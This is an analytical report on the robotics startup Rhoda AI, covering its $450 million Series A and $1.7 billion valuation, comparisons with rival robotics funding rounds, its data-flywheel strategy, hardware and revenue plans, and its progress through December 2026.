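It is weaker evidence that he will deliver on time. Early investors in QuantumScape paid far less per share than people who bought after the listing, so they could make a large profit even though the company missed its targets by years. The directors shared responsibility for overseeing QuantumScape as it fell behind, so they are not neutral judges of the delay. And they know Singh mainly from networking and batteries, so their trust in him is weak evidence of whether a video model can run a robot reliably.

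The Volkswagen connection could also help Rhoda win a customer, because the car maker has dozens of factories. SiliconANGLE reported successful tests with an automotive firm, but Rhoda hasn't identified the firm, and Leitmotif's investment doesn't show that Volkswagen has tried or ordered a robot.

Premji Invest was not one of QuantumScape's well-known backers. If it led the round, Rhoda probably negotiated the price with a firm that had less reason to favour Singh than Khosla or Doerr did. Singh had said he wanted investors he had worked with before, and a price set entirely by those investors would have been a poorer test of what Rhoda was worth.

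### Patnam's data flywheel

Patnam's main argument for investing is that the first company to deploy capable robots in factories at scale will start a "data flywheel". The robots will record the unusual situations they encounter, and engineers will use the recordings to improve the model. A better model can do more jobs, so customers will buy more robots, which will record more data. Competitors who start later would have trouble catching up.

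Singh made the same argument to Chaddha and used it to explain why Rhoda began with a few jobs in manufacturing and logistics. He argued that each deployment should make the model good enough for a slightly wider range of tasks, until it can do almost anything.

The argument is strongest for rare events. Suppose a certain kind of jam happens once in 100,000 cycles. A robot that completes 720 two-minute cycles a day would encounter it about once every 139 days, while a fleet of 1,000 would encounter it about seven times a day. No laboratory would stage that many jams, and the people there would never think of many other kinds.

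Rhoda's design is also well suited to learning from a fleet. A working robot records its camera images and joint movements, so every cycle adds an example of which movement produced which change in the picture. The inverse dynamics model needs these pairs, and a failed attempt can be as informative as a successful one. Learning what the robot should have done instead is harder and may still require a human demonstration.

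However, the flywheel is hard to reconcile with Rhoda's claim that it needs very little robot data. Wooten told Koetsier that eight to ten hours are enough to teach a complex task. If that were all the data a new job required, a competitor with a similar video model could copy Rhoda's progress in a couple of weeks, and a head start in data would give Rhoda little advantage. Both claims can be true only if the first ten hours make a robot competent and a vast amount of further experience makes it dependable. That is quite plausible, but then the ten-hour figure leaves out most of the data a factory robot needs.

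The advantage may also shrink with time. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate, and that Rhoda always has ten times as much data as its nearest rival. Early on, Rhoda's robots might fail in 1% of cycles and the rival's in 2%, which is about seven stoppages a day compared with 14. After both have collected a hundred times more data, the rates fall to 0.25% and 0.5%, or about two stoppages a day compared with four. Rhoda's robots are still twice as reliable, but many customers would by then accept a cheaper robot from the rival. Patnam expects a "compounding advantage", but that requires the extra reliability to let Rhoda's robots do new work that the rival's can't.

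Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Tesla could collect driving data from millions of customers' cars, but Waymo, with a far smaller fleet, was the first to run driverless taxis across several American cities. Sensors, maps and careful engineering evidently made up for Waymo's smaller supply of data.

Rhoda's competitors can also gather training data without first putting robots in factories. Mind Robotics, which grew out of the electric-car maker Rivian, plans to train its robots on Rivian's manufacturing data, according to Mayfield's newsletter. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* describes a startup, Human Archive, that attaches cameras to gig workers' heads. Another, Shift, offers to clean people's apartments for free if it can film the job. These videos show human hands, so they have the same limits as Rhoda's internet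 clips, but the startups can choose to film tasks that internet video covers badly.

Data ownership could be a further obstacle. A factory's video may show unreleased products or processes that the customer wants to keep from competitors. If a customer refuses to let Rhoda train a shared model on recordings from its site, the robots there won't help improve that model. Rhoda's customer contracts are private.

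Patnam describes the reward for whichever company is first and says that Rhoda has the technology, ambition and ability to build a large business, but he does not predict that Rhoda will be first. His argument is a good reason to give a promising company enough money to deploy quickly, but a weaker reason to think that Rhoda will win, especially since any of its rivals could make the same argument.

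### What a $1.7 billion valuation means here

Rhoda AI gave no valuation in its release, and Singh did not disclose one on TBPN, according to the digest. The $1.7 billion figure comes from press reports. Sriram's Reuters report and Axios both gave it without saying whether it included the new money. SiliconANGLE says the round brought the valuation to $1.7 billion, which suggests a post-money figure, and Simplify's summary of the Bloomberg article explicitly gives "$1.7 billion post-money".

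That is probably right. Bloomberg's articles on similar companies, such as Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, also give valuations that include the money raised. A pre-money figure is unlikely but would change the result considerably:

| Reading of $1.7 billion | Before the new money | After the new money | Share bought with $450 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money (probable) | $1.25 billion | $1.7 billion | 26.5% |
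| Pre-money | $1.7 billion | $2.15 billion | 20.9% |

The 26.5% belongs to everyone who bought shares in the round, including any early backers that invested again. The calculation assumes that every investor paid the same price. If, say, $230 million of the total had arrived earlier in return for a promise of shares at a 20% discount, that money would buy shares worth $287.5 million at the full price, and buyers in the round would own about 30% of Rhoda.

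The founders and earlier shareholders may not hold all of the other 73.5%. New investors often ask a company to set aside shares for future employees before they invest, so that only the existing owners' stakes shrink. If Rhoda reserved 10%, the existing owners would keep 63.5%, worth about $1.08 billion at the round's price instead of $1.25 billion. Rhoda's split between founders, staff and early investors is not public.

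### The terms that remain private

The terms attached to the shares can matter as much as the price if the company does badly. With the usual liquidation preference, the Series A investors would do better by converting to common shares only if Rhoda sold for more than $1.7 billion.

If the company sold for $1 billion, and setting aside any preferences from earlier rounds, a 26.5% share would be worth $265 million, so the investors would instead take back their $450 million and leave $550 million for everyone else. Some investors negotiate "participating" shares, which return their money and also give them a share of what remains. With those, they would collect about $596 million, leaving about $404 million for the other owners. Two companies with the same headline valuation can therefore be worth very different amounts to their founders and employees.

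Investors may also have an anti-dilution clause, under which their shares would convert into more common shares if Rhoda later sold new shares for less than the investors paid. If Rhoda had to do this in a weak market, the clause would further reduce the percentage of the company owned by Singh and the staff.

It is also unclear whether Rhoda AI has received all the money. The release says the company "has raised" $450 million, which suggests that it has, but startups sometimes use the same words for commitments. Investors sometimes promise a large sum but pay part of it only when the company reaches a technical goal, as Volkswagen did with QuantumScape in 2020.

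It is also unclear who controls Rhoda. Chaddha has a board seat, but the published accounts don't name the other directors or give the voting rights of each class of share. Singh told Cremades that the directors of a private company are usually its main shareholders, and that a single one can have more control than any director of a public company. The documents that would show whether Singh or anyone else has that much control over Rhoda aren't public.

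### How the round compares

Agrawal (2026), in *US Series A Weekly Funding Roundup (Mar 10-17, 2026)*, counted nine American Series A rounds worth $1.20 billion in total. Rhoda's was the second largest, after Mind Robotics' $500 million round. The other seven companies raised about $250 million combined, or $36 million each on average. Cremades told Singh that Rhoda's Series A was probably among the largest he had heard of.

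The table compares Rhoda with other robotics companies. The Genesis AI figures come from Voss's report on that company's November round. Where a report doesn't specify whether a valuation includes the new money, the last column treats it as included.

| Company | Date and stage | Raised | Valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bot Company | March 2025 | $150 million | $2 billion | About 7.5% |
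| FieldAI | August 2025, two rounds | $405 million | Not announced | Unknown |
| Physical Intelligence | November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | 10.7% |
| Skild AI | January 2026, Series C | About $1.4 billion | Over $14 billion | About 10% |
| Rhoda AI | March 2026, Series A | $450 million | $1.7 billion | 26.5% |
| Mind Robotics | March 2026, Series A | $500 million | About $2 billion | About 25% |
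| Physical Intelligence | March 2026, in talks | About $1 billion | Over $11 billion | About 9% |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | 20% |
| Humanoid | July 2026, Series A | $152 million | $1.35 billion | About 11% |
| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | 14.3% |

Rhoda sold a larger share of itself than any other company with a figure in the table. Part of the reason is that companies usually give up more in early rounds, when their shares are cheap. Rhoda was also developing a large video model and a robot at the same time, which takes far more money than most startups need for their first product. Singh told Cremades that the company required "a really solid balance sheet". If the $450 million includes earlier investments, though, the figure combines more than one sale and isn't strictly comparable with the others.

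Physical Intelligence and Skild AI are limited comparisons for Rhoda because both were further along. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) describes a Series C led by SoftBank. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) lists the investors in that company's November round. Physical Intelligence already had a prominent model, π0.5, which researchers use as a baseline. Investors valued both companies several times higher than Rhoda, but they also had more public evidence to go on.

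Generalist AI is a much closer match. It began in 2024, as Rhoda did, and raised only slightly less money three months later, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Excluding the new money, Generalist was valued at $1.6 billion and Mind Robotics at about $1.5 billion, compared with $1.25 billion for Rhoda. So Rhoda's investors paid about the market price or a little less. Those who invested because they admired Singh don't seem to have paid much extra for his involvement.

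SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) implies that Humanoid, a London company, was worth about $1.2 billion before the investment, almost the same as Rhoda, although it raised only a third as much. Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, reports that the company claims 34,000 pre-orders and has arranged for Bosch to make its wheeled robots. Pre-orders often commit customers to very little, so they are a poor guide to future sales. But Rhoda announced neither orders nor an outside manufacturer with its own round.

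High valuations for robotics companies without revenue were common well before Rhoda's launch. The Bot Company, which wants to build household robots, had no product on sale when investors valued it at $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Former Cruise CEO Vogt's robotics startup valued at $2 billion*. An earlier investment had valued it at $550 million. Reuters also cites data firm PitchBook's estimate that venture investors put $6.1 billion into robotics in all of 2024. Skild, Mind and Rhoda raised $2.35 billion in the first three months of 2026, more than a third of that amount.

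Valuations in such a market can change quickly. Skild's more than tripled in seven months, and Bloomberg reported that Physical Intelligence was discussing a price that would double its valuation in four months. Genesis AI, which Forbes had paired with Rhoda in October 2025, closed its $500 million round in November 2026 at $3.5 billion post-money, according to Voss. Its pre-money valuation was therefore $3 billion, 2.4 times Rhoda's in March. Rhoda's value may have risen just as fast, or fallen, but a private company usually gets a new valuation only when it next sells shares.

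## How Rhoda said it would spend the money, and what followed by December 2026

In its launch release, Rhoda AI said it would spend the $450 million on research and engineering, more industrial deployments and customer pilots, and a larger team. It published no budget, so outsiders cannot tell how much each will get. Five weeks later, in *VP of Hardware* (2026), an advertisement for an executive to take its robots "from concept through volume production", the company said it was also investing heavily in hardware and manufacturing. The release did not list these among the uses, though they may be the most expensive part of the plan.

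### What the work costs

Robotics.press, a site that scores robotics companies, warns that the computing needed to train models and the engineering needed at each customer's site could use up the money before much revenue arrives. Rhoda's computing bill is private. As an illustration, 2,000 AI chips rented all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $53 million.

Salaries probably cost less. Clera lists pay at Rhoda from $170,000, the low end for a finance manager, to $300,000, the high end for a robot-learning researcher. Built In, another job site, listed 73 employees at Rhoda in late November 2026. At an average salary of $225,000, plus 30% for benefits and taxes, they would cost about $21 million a year.

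Rhoda also pays people to operate robots remotely. Its job advertisement *Robot Pilot* describes "Tier 2" pilots as high-output teleoperators who reliably collect good data. A company that only occasionally needed ten hours of recordings would probably not need tiers of pilots. Rhoda may be teaching its robots many tasks at once, or it may need more data per task than its launch figures imply.

In July 2026 the company also sought someone in Munich to run its European installations. According to Rhoda AI's *Field Deployment Lead* (2026), this person prepares the site, installs the robots, runs acceptance tests with the customer's engineers, trains contract operators, and keeps spare parts at the factory. At the first German site, the new hire works the day shift alongside the operators and later hands that shift over to "the third contract operator", so Rhoda apparently expects one operator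 on each of three daily shifts.

Whether the robots make money depends heavily on how many of them those operators can look after. If each operator costs $60,000 a year, three cost $180,000, while a robot brings in only about $100,000, based on Mayfield's revenue estimate. Three operators looking after one robot would lose money, but if they looked after six, they would cost $30,000 per robot. Rhoda hasn't said how many robots the site will have or how long it expects to need the operators.

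Each new job also needs some equipment of its own. Teal's *Application Engineer*, a copy of another Rhoda job advertisement, describes an engineer who designs grippers, tools and workstations for customers' particular uses. Conventional automation has the same expense, which general-purpose robots are supposed to reduce. The cost per site will fall if Rhoda can reuse most of these designs, but if every factory needs its own, Rhoda will grow more like an engineering contractor than a software company.

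Manufacturing is the hardest cost to estimate. Boston Dynamics (2026), a much older robot maker, plans to spend $100 million, more than a fifth of Rhoda's Series A, on a centre in Massachusetts for manufacturing, research and training. Rhoda may avoid much of that expense because it intends to work with contract manufacturers, which already own factories. It would still have to pay for design, tooling, testing and the first batches of robots.

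The illustrative computing bill and payroll add up to about $74 million a year, not counting the cost of building robots. At that rate, $450 million would last about six years. If Rhoda had received about $230 million of it during the stealth period and already spent that money, the rest would last about three years.

Rhoda's job advertisements give some new evidence that the $450 million includes the early money. On April 15, after the launch, the company was still telling recruits it had raised "over $400M". By July the figure was "over $450M", still far below $680 million. The April wording might have been left over from an older advertisement, but someone had evidently updated it by July.

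### A robot that can lift 25 kilograms all day

Most existing humanoids, "to be candid, are toys," Singh said in Automated's *Chef Robotics, NVIDIA buys Hugging Face, World Labs' new model, and more* (2026), a newsletter from the trade group Association for Advancing Automation. He said they can lift only a small weight, and can't do even that reliably day after day.

He gave more specific requirements in his launch-day interview with TBPN. According to TBPN Digest, Rhoda wanted a robot that could keep lifting 25 kilograms through a full working day, run reliably for three years, and move in a way that an AI model could simulate accurately. Other sources support most of this. Simplify lists a rated load of 25 kilograms for the two arms together and a peak of 40. Andrew Wooten also told Koetsier about the three-year requirement. Only the digest mentions the simulation requirement.

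The difference between rated and peak load matters because a robot that replaces a worker has to lift boxes for hours. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat it produces rises with the square of the current. Ignoring the weight of the arm, lifting 40 kilograms therefore produces about two and a half times as much heat as lifting 25. A robot can lift the heavier load briefly and then cool down, but it can't keep doing so for hours. Wooten said many humanoids have a rated load of about three kilograms, and that a maker who advertises ten may mean the peak.

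Building a robot that works reliably for three years is hard because so many parts can fail. Two seven-jointed arms have 14 joints. If each joint has a 99% chance of lasting three years, about one robot in eight will have at least one joint fail in that time. As an example of an unacceptable machine, Wooten described one that burns out an actuator, the motor unit that drives a joint, every week.

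The digest calls the third requirement "linear kinematics", a loose phrase, since a hand on a rotating joint moves in an arc. The digest contrasts this with machines that stretch or give, so Singh probably meant that the joints should move as far as the computer tells them to, whatever the load. If an arm sags by one degree under a heavy box, a hand 80 centimetres away ends up about 1.4 centimetres too low. Rhoda's inverse dynamics model would have to learn how that error changes with the weight and the arm's position. A stiffer arm simplifies the translation from video to movement, which was the weak point in MIT's tests of a similar design.

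A stiff robot does more damage when it bumps into something and has more trouble feeling its way through a task such as inserting a plug, so some designers build give into the joints. Rhoda would have to compensate for the stiffness with sensors and fast control instead.

Wooten also raised the problem of safety certification. He said virtually no humanoids had the certificates that factories require, such as a CE mark in Europe or compliance with a UL standard in the United States. One requirement is an emergency stop. A legged robot that suddenly loses power can fall on somebody, while one on wheels stays upright. Rhoda chose wheels partly for this reason and partly because a wheeled base can carry more weight and a larger battery.

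The industrial arms that Rhoda already buys have the necessary strength and certificates, but they usually stand on a fixed platform, so they can do only the jobs within reach. Wooten said that if there were a robot that combined mobility with the other requirements, "we would just buy it."

That reasoning may not hold for long. The Beijing company Galbot has introduced an industrial robot that it says can continuously carry up to 50 kilograms with its two arms (van der Hoeven, *Galbot Introduces S1 Industrial Robot with 50-Kilogram Dual-Arm Payload*). Another Chinese robot maker, AGIBOT, added a heavy-payload industrial robot to its range in July (AGIBOT, 2026). Payload alone doesn't meet Rhoda's requirements, and neither machine has a public three-year record. But a robot that can carry twice Rhoda's target payload makes it harder to argue that nobody else is building suitable hardware.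 Rhoda's stronger reason for building its own is control over how the machine and the model fit together.

### Selling, renting or licensing

Rhoda has discussed several ways of earning money, which differ mainly in who pays for the robot first.

| Way to earn revenue | What the customer pays | Cost to Rhoda before revenue arrives | What was public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling robots | A purchase price | Building each robot | No price or sales plan |
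| Renting robots | A regular fee | Building, installing and supporting each robot | A European subsidiary to offer it |
| Licensing FutureVision to robot makers | A fee for the software | Adapting the model to each maker's robot | An intention to do so "over time" |
| Offering the model for arms that customers already own | Probably a fee based on use | Integration and support | A plan, with KUKA arms as an example |

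Rhoda AI seems to plan mainly to rent out its robots. In the July advertisement, it said it had set up Rhoda AI Europe GmbH, its first foreign subsidiary, partly to offer robots as a service. Mayfield likewise describes the company as selling work rather than robots.

In the home market, the robot NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, according to ASME's *Technology Focus*. The rent adds up to the purchase price in about 40 months. A renter who returns the robot after six months has paid about $3,000, and the maker then has to find another customer for it.

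Factories may find the same offer attractive because they avoid a large purchase and can end the contract if the robot disappoints, which leaves Rhoda with the risk. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to build and $30,000 a year to support, and brings in $100,000 a year. Only the revenue figure follows from Mayfield's estimate. Rhoda would be $30,000 behind after one year but $110,000 ahead after three. It would lose money on a robot that wore out after a year, so the three-year reliability target matters financially as well as technically. Building 1,000 such robots would cost $100 million up front, nearly a quarter of the Series A.

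Licensing needs far less capital, since another company builds the robots. The TBPN summary describes a related offer, in which customers' software would send requests to Rhoda's model through an API and could use it to run machines such as KUKA robot arms. This market could be large, because factories already own many arms that repeat fixed movements.

Building robots could help Rhoda sell licences. A robot maker is more likely to trust software that already runs machines in a factory, and Rhoda's engineers would learn which failures come from the model and which from the hardware. Rhoda could also give licensees a working design to copy.

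It could also hinder licensing. A humanoid maker that licensed FutureVision would depend on a competitor, and might have to share details of its robot or recordings from its customers' factories. Rhoda would be tempted to keep its best model for its own machines. Google manages a similar conflict, making its own phones while supplying Android to Samsung and others, but its phones have never made up most of the Android market. TBPN Digest compares Rhoda's approach to Apple's, and Apple doesn't license the iPhone's operating system.

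Singh wants his own hardware because many robots are hard for a model to simulate, but the same problem would make licensees' robots hard to support. Stiff industrial arms should be the easiest, which may be why he mentioned KUKA. Other companies' humanoids would be harder, particularly those with flexible joints. Licensing to arm makers or their customers therefore looks more practical, at least at first, than fulfilling the launch release's broader promise that FutureVision would work across different kinds of hardware.

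### From the launch to December 2026

Rhoda's public activity after March consisted mostly of interviews and job advertisements. The advertisements are informative because a company has to tell candidates what they will be doing.

In the Munich advertisement, Rhoda said it would have "the first industrial deployments in the field by Q4-2026". Evidently it had none in July, at least by its own definition. That fits Wooten's description of the earlier work as proofs of concept but seems inconsistent with the launch release, in which Rhoda promised an "expansion" of industrial deployments.

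A June copy of the same advertisement, Rhoda AI's *Field Deployment Lead*, places the first site in Wolfsburg, with an initial phase of one to two months. Volkswagen, a financial backer of Rhoda's investor Leitmotif, is based there, and SiliconANGLE had reported in March that Rhoda had run tests with an automotive firm. The location makes a Volkswagen connection much more likely, and Volkswagen is an obvious guess for the customer, but Rhoda doesn't name one. The customer could also be one of the many suppliers near the Wolfsburg plant. The advertisement ends by mentioning "Tier-1" production environments, and in the car industry a Tier 1 company supplies parts directly to the car maker.

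The first robots there will probably use arms that Rhoda has bought. Wooten said Rhoda would ship its model to production customers in 2026 on another company's hardware, and the advertisement lists experience with Flexiv Rizon arms or comparable machines as a qualification. The Rizon has seven joints, like the arm Wooten described, so Flexiv may be the supplier he declined to name.

By August Rhoda was also preparing to support robots remotely. On the job board of its investor Prelude Ventures, it advertised for a *Fleet Response Engineer*, who would be the first engineer to respond when "something goes wrong on a deployed robot" and the people on site can't fix it. It also sought a *Senior Fleet Software Engineer* with experience of staged updates, which are installed on a few machines first and reversed automatically if they cause trouble. The fleet hiring may be a sign that Rhoda had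 robots in the field, as Simplify suggests, but a company that expected its first robots by the end of the year would also have needed these people by then.

In September, Singh told Automated why Rhoda had not yet announced its own robot. He said the company didn't want to show hardware or software that wasn't "ready for prime time", even if that delayed its announcements. He did not want Rhoda to be one more company showing demonstrations without a product it could deploy. He also said that Rhoda had been working on a complete hardware and software system since its earliest days, though it had not officially announced one.

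The location of Rhoda's offices is less clear. The launch release came from Palo Alto, and in June Rhoda AI's *Robot Software Engineer* listing advertised a job on humanoid robots in Mountain View. By November Built In was showing openings in Sunnyvale and Munich, and Simplify now gives San Jose as the headquarters. Munich is the only clear expansion. The four Californian cities are close together, so Rhoda may have moved as it outgrew its space, or the job sites may be mixing up headquarters, laboratories and workshops.

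Hiring was one of the three stated uses of the money, but it is also unclear how much the team has grown. Simplify listed 44 open jobs in November, and filling all of them would increase the workforce of 73 by 60%. But Simplify shows growth of −4% over six months, presumably in headcount. Job sites estimate such figures imperfectly, and one departure changes the percentage noticeably at a company this size. Rhoda was certainly trying to hire, but there is little sign that it had grown much. MIT's Vincent Sitzmann had joined only as an adviser.

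By early December, Rhoda did not appear to have launched its robot, named a customer or licensee, or announced another funding round. It had not publicly confirmed that the Wolfsburg deployment had begun, but it still had almost four weeks to meet its fourth-quarter date. A customer may also want to test a robot for months before letting anyone publicise it.

### Could Rhoda be first at scale?

Singh made a much bolder claim in the September interview: "We could be the first autonomous manipulation-capable robot that's deployed at scale." The claim surprised the writer. Dozens of industrial humanoids were already on the market or close to it, and Rhoda had not yet announced its own robot.

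The claim depends heavily on what counts as scale. Rivals had real deployments in 2026, but most were small or did a narrow range of work:

- Agility Robotics supplies its humanoid Digit to Schaeffler, a German manufacturer, where it fetches and carries bins in a car-parts factory. According to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, the small number of humanoids in industry roughly match the cost of human labour.
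- Robot.com's small fleet of wheeled humanoids could do 19 tasks at launch, and Particle.news lists a golf course in New York among the customers.
- Humanoids also went to work at BMW and other large manufacturers around the time of Rhoda's launch, as Robotics.press noted.
- FieldAI's chief executive said its software was in use at hundreds of sites worldwide. The announcement that Automated covered concerned inspection and mapping, which require a robot to move around but not to handle objects.

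Robot.com's business model is the closest comparison to Rhoda's. In *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), the company promises a working robot within eight to twelve weeks under a rental contract. Its machine is more modest than the one Rhoda is planning, but Robot.com had paying customers and a named product while Rhoda was still preparing its first site.

None of these deployments is large by the standards of industrial robotics, so Singh is right that the position was still open for a general-purpose robot. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), a review of what robots can do without human control, reports that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Singh must mean a robot that can learn many different tasks. If "manipulation-capable" included robots built for one kind of job, his claim would already be wrong, because Amazon has used camera-guided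 arms to pick and sort items in its warehouses for years.

Even on that reading, Rhoda would have to finish the robot, certify it, find a manufacturer and build hundreds of machines before a rival with robots already in factories could add to its fleet. It might manage this if those rivals' robots prove too weak or unreliable for customers to order more. TNW's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (2026) offers some evidence of disappointment, citing enterprise deployments in which satisfaction among buyers was as low as 23%. But Rhoda's customers may be just as hard to please.

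Singh at least worded his claim cautiously. He said Rhoda "could" be first and gave no year, whereas QuantumScape had published detailed forecasts that it then missed. As a result, the date in the job advertisement is the only target outsiders can use to judge Rhoda's progress.

### Customers and revenue

Robotics.press made the main criticism of Rhoda soon after the launch. The site said every sign of commercial progress came from the company or its investors, with no named customers, published revenue or independently confirmed deployments. It also objected that Rhoda had named no executives for operations, field service or safety certification, and suggested watching for a first customer, licensing deal or revenue figure over the following 12 to 18 months.

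Rhoda has since at least tried to close the staffing gap. Its vice-president of hardware would oversee certification, and its field lead in Europe would manage service. The rest of the criticism still applied in December, although the 12 months had not yet passed.

Singh says Rhoda talks only about things it is confident it can deploy. He did not name customers on TBPN. According to Simplify, Rhoda's website claims customers in car making, general manufacturing, logistics and online retail but does not identify them. Manufacturers often insist on secrecy because a supplier's announcement can reveal plans for a factory or alarm its workers. A company that had yet to make its first deployments would also have little revenue to report.

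This is a good reason to keep an unfinished robot out of sight, but not to withhold the results of finished tests. Rhoda chose to publicise the factory evaluation in March, and could have reported the number of cycles and failures without naming the customer.
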